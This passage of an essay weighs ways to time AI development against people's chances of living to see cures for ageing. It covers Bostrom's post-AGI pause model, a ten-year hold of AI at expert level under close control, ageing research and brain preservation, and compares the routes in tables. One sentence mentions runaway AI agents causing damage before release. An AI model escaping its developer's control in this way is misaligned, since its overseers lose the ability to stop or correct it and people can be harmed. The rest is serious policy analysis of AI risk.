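Bostrom bases his case for pausing between reaching AGI and deploying it fully on his multiphase model, used earlier to estimate pauses after a cure. Before AGI, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can run it in a closed environment, try to make it fail, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress, which soon fades, a "safety windfall".

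If safety improves on the slower of his two schedules, a pause of three and a half months lowers a 50% risk to 35%. Another year lowers it to 26%, but the five years after that lower it only to 20%. In his eight scenarios, the best pause lasts between about four months and four years when the starting risk is 50%, and at most 6.3 years at any starting risk.

These pauses are short partly because Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%. At that rate, extending the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years reduces a person's chance of reaching the cures from 72% to 68%. At the real rate of about 0.75%, the same extension raises it from 73% to 76%.

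Bostrom also considers a case where the decision-maker can bring AGI forward. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly safety progress before AGI, the best course is to get AGI immediately and launch superintelligence 1.3 years later, even if AGI would otherwise be 20 years away. This is because a month of safety work achieves more once researchers have the finished system.

This is a serious argument for racing, but only until companies reach AGI. It also assumes that the race itself does no harm. If companies reach AGI at about the same time, none of them will be far enough ahead to pause. OpenAI's runaway agents also showed that a model can do damage before its developer releases it.

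A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Even a single crude test like this, run at the outset, would lower the average estimate to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

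Bostrom's best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and late if it keeps failing, which isn't possible with a pause of fixed length. On his slower schedule, the first three tests come after about two, seven and 20 months, but the fourth takes six years. If superintelligence has to find the cures, people who wait for the cures before slowing down will have taken the risk of launching it before seeing any of these results.

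The length of a pause depends mostly on who arranges it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time different levels of political support would secure for safety work. Applying Bostrom's slower schedule to those estimates gives these results:

| Who secures the time | Length of pause | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching the cures |
|---|---|---|---|
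| Nobody | none | 50% | 50% |
| Leading company | 2–9 months | 41–31% | 59–69% |
| US government | 1–3 years | 28–24% | 71–74% |
| International deal | 10 years | 19% | 75% |

A short pause is attractive because a company with a nine-month lead could achieve about 60% of the risk reduction of a ten-year deal without needing its rivals to agree to anything. However, the case for a short pause depends on Bostrom's rates of safety progress, which he chose for illustration.

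### Holding AI at expert level for ten years

Greenblatt's case for a longer delay requires safety research to stay productive much longer than Bostrom assumes. He would hold AI at or somewhat below the level of top human experts for about ten years, keep it under close control, and use it for safety research and medicine.

If this work kept cutting the risk by 25% a year after the first few months, the risk would fall from 50% to about 2% in ten years. A person would have a 91% chance of reaching the cures. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, the chance would be 76%, which is better than after his short pause. Whether a ten-year wait is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether thousands of expert-level AIs can keep finding useful safety work after the easy problems are solved.

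Greenblatt also hopes that controlled AIs could reduce or delay deaths during the delay. They probably couldn't prevent many, because a treatment that AI designed in the first year would reach patients roughly when the delay ended. But people would know whether expert-level AI could treat ageing before they decided whether to launch superintelligence. If it could, they would have the long lives the plan promises without having taken its biggest risk.

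The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a delay in detail. It recommends, but does not forecast, that the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that another, Thomas Larsen, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

Life would still change extremely fast during a slowdown. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe a slowdown in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Voters might find such job losses harder to accept than the delay.

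*A short summary of AI 2040* favors a limited delay over a permanent pause. It predicts that a complete pause would collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse conditions. A longer pause also gives secret projects more time to succeed. Those are good reasons to use the time well, but a ten-year deal could collapse too.

This route requires more from rivals at the start than any of the others. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without fearing that the other will cut corners. The countries would have to agree before AI surpasses top experts, which some forecasters expect to happen before 2028. *Plan A by AI 2040* warns that AI will help little with enforcement at first, but predicts that AI-based tools such as reliable lie detection will make the deal more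 stable later.

Data centres are also only part of the problem. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The scenario tries to slow progress in algorithms, but the reader wanted legal limits on sharing new ideas. Another participant answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Even if such an algorithm were kept secret from the public, both governments might have it, and each could then run it without the other knowing.

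Even a successful deal would leave some risk of catastrophe. If using expert-level AI carried a 0.5% risk each year, ten years of use would add about five percentage points to the total.

### Paying for ageing research directly

Wood presents his mouse experiments as work on AI safety because he hopes progress against ageing would make people less willing to gamble on AI. He wants the experiments to complement regulation and selective pauses, and he thinks a campaign that offers longer lives will win more support than one that only asks for sacrifices.

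Several people have made similar arguments in online forums. One used to worry that enthusiasm for life extension made AI more dangerous, since people who believed that only superintelligence could save them would hurry to build it. The same writer now thinks this enthusiasm could help slow AI down if people come to expect the cures from medicine instead. People might also accept a pause more easily if it exempted medical AI, although medical work might still contribute to general AI.

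There is little evidence for any of this. Wood offers no survey or experiment, and he accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the race. A critic of a similar forum post objected that there was no evidence that fear of ageing motivates AI developers. The poster replied that people hide their wish to live forever because the subject is taboo. That may be true, but we would see the same lack of evidence if fear of ageing did not motivate them.

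The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly middle-aged and can expect decades more life, so money and power seem more likely motives than fear of death. Fear of death could still matter politically, because "people are dying" is a more appealing reason to keep developing AI than profit. A survey experiment could test Wood's idea cheaply. Researchers could tell half of a group of AI developers about a real advance against ageing, then ask the whole group how much AI risk they would accept.

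Good news about ageing could also have the opposite effect. If AI helped to find the treatment, people might credit AI and want more of it. Another forum writer, who favours longevity research, says developers might rush to build AGI to extend the gains.

Even if people responded as Bostrom's formula implies, modest treatments would make them only moderately more careful. Wood suggests, as an illustration, that by 2035 widely available treatments could make older people at least five years younger biologically. By Gompertz's law, a five-year reduction would cut their mortality by about 35%. If everyone's mortality fell that much, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model with 10% yearly safety progress would drop from 19% to 13%.

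Ageing research could be worth funding for its own sake. In the online discussion where Habryka and Greenblatt debated repeated risk, another participant estimated that the AI industry spent around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research received far less than $10 billion. This participant wanted to spend the $200 billion on longevity instead, and thought this would do at least as much to cure ageing, with almost no risk of extinction.

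Habryka doubted this. He guessed that investment in AGI would do much better than general biomedical investment if the only goal were to solve ageing, because humanity "just isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand". Drug development has been slow and prone to failure, which supports his view. But faster cures may not be better for people alive today if they come with a risk of killing everyone.

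Suppose AGI would bring the cures in ten years at a 30% risk of catastrophe, while ageing research would take 30 years and carry no AI risk. At today's death rate, someone alive now has a 65% chance of living to see the cures with AGI and an 80% chance with ageing research. The second figure is somewhat too high, because death rates will rise as today's population ages. Ageing research would need about an 81% chance of succeeding on time to match AGI. At Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate, the chances of living to see the cures are 55% with AGI and 47% with ageing research.

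Habryka himself thought that rushing towards AGI the way companies do now would probably be a mistake even for someone who cared only about people alive today. People also don't have to choose between funding AI and funding longevity research. On the other participant's figures, doubling the funding for longevity research would take less than 5% of what the AI industry spends.

Longevity researchers can start without an agreement from rivals, but they may need one to finish in time, since even the success in mice that Wood hopes for may not come until 2030. The forum writer who favours longevity research concedes that it probably can't reduce AI risk if AGI arrives within ten years. Funding this research therefore works better alongside an AI slowdown than as a substitute for one.

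### Preserving the brains of the dying

Fewer lives would be lost during each year of waiting if doctors could preserve people who were about to die and revive them later. Brain preservation uses chemicals and cold to hold the brain's structure in place. Supporters, including Yudkowsky and Soares, hope future medicine could repair the person or recreate their mind from that structure.

The idea depends on how brains store memories. Neurons can stop firing during deep anaesthesia or severe cooling without the person losing their memories, which suggests that long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons. But no one has revived a preserved human brain, and even a superintelligence couldn't restore information that preservation had destroyed.

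Researchers who favour brain preservation have surveyed neuroscientists and doctors about it. The neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. The doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a preserved patient could be revived. The second figure is probably more relevant, but both are opinions about a technology that does not yet exist. Decoding a memory from a preserved brain would be much stronger evidence, and researchers working on that expect to do it within five years.

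Bostrom sets mind uploading aside and leaves brain preservation out of his models, but a small change to his formula gives an estimate of preservation's effect. Suppose everyone who died during a delay was preserved, and a successful superintelligence could revive a quarter of them. With 10% yearly safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in his simplest model would grow from 9.4 years to 12.4. If only one dying person in ten was preserved, the best wait would grow by just three months. Brain preservation would therefore have to become cheap and common before it gave society much reason to wait longer, though it might change the decision of an individual who had already signed up.

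Preservation needs no cooperation from rivals and would help most during a long delay, when more people would otherwise die. It offers no protection from an AI catastrophe, because preserved people depend on somebody surviving to look after them.

### The routes side by side

The table uses the real death rate. Where superintelligence brings the cures, the table also uses Bostrom's slower safety schedule, with a starting risk of 50%. The row in which weaker AI finds the cures instead uses the earlier illustration of a 2% yearly risk from racing, with ten years of discovery and ten of trials. The ten-year figures leave out any danger from using expert-level AI during the delay.

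| Route | Risk of AI catastrophe before the cures | Chance that someone alive today reaches them | What it needs from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, if only superintelligence can find the cures | 50% | 50% | Nothing before the launch, then a joint slowdown |
| The plan, if weaker AI can find them | 18% if the race stops when trials begin, 33% if it stops at approval | 70% or 57% | A joint slowdown at the switch point |
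| Pause for 1.3 years after AGI | 26% | 73% | A company with a long enough lead, or a short deal |
| Hold AI at expert level for ten years | 19%, or 2% if safety research stays productive | 75% or 91% | A verified deal before AI passes top experts |
| Fund ageing research and halt dangerous AI, with cures in 30 years | Close to zero if the halt holds | 80% if the research succeeds | Nothing for the research, but 30 years of restraint |
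| Hold AI for ten years and preserve everyone who dies | 19% | 77% if a quarter can be revived | The same deal as for the ten-year hold |
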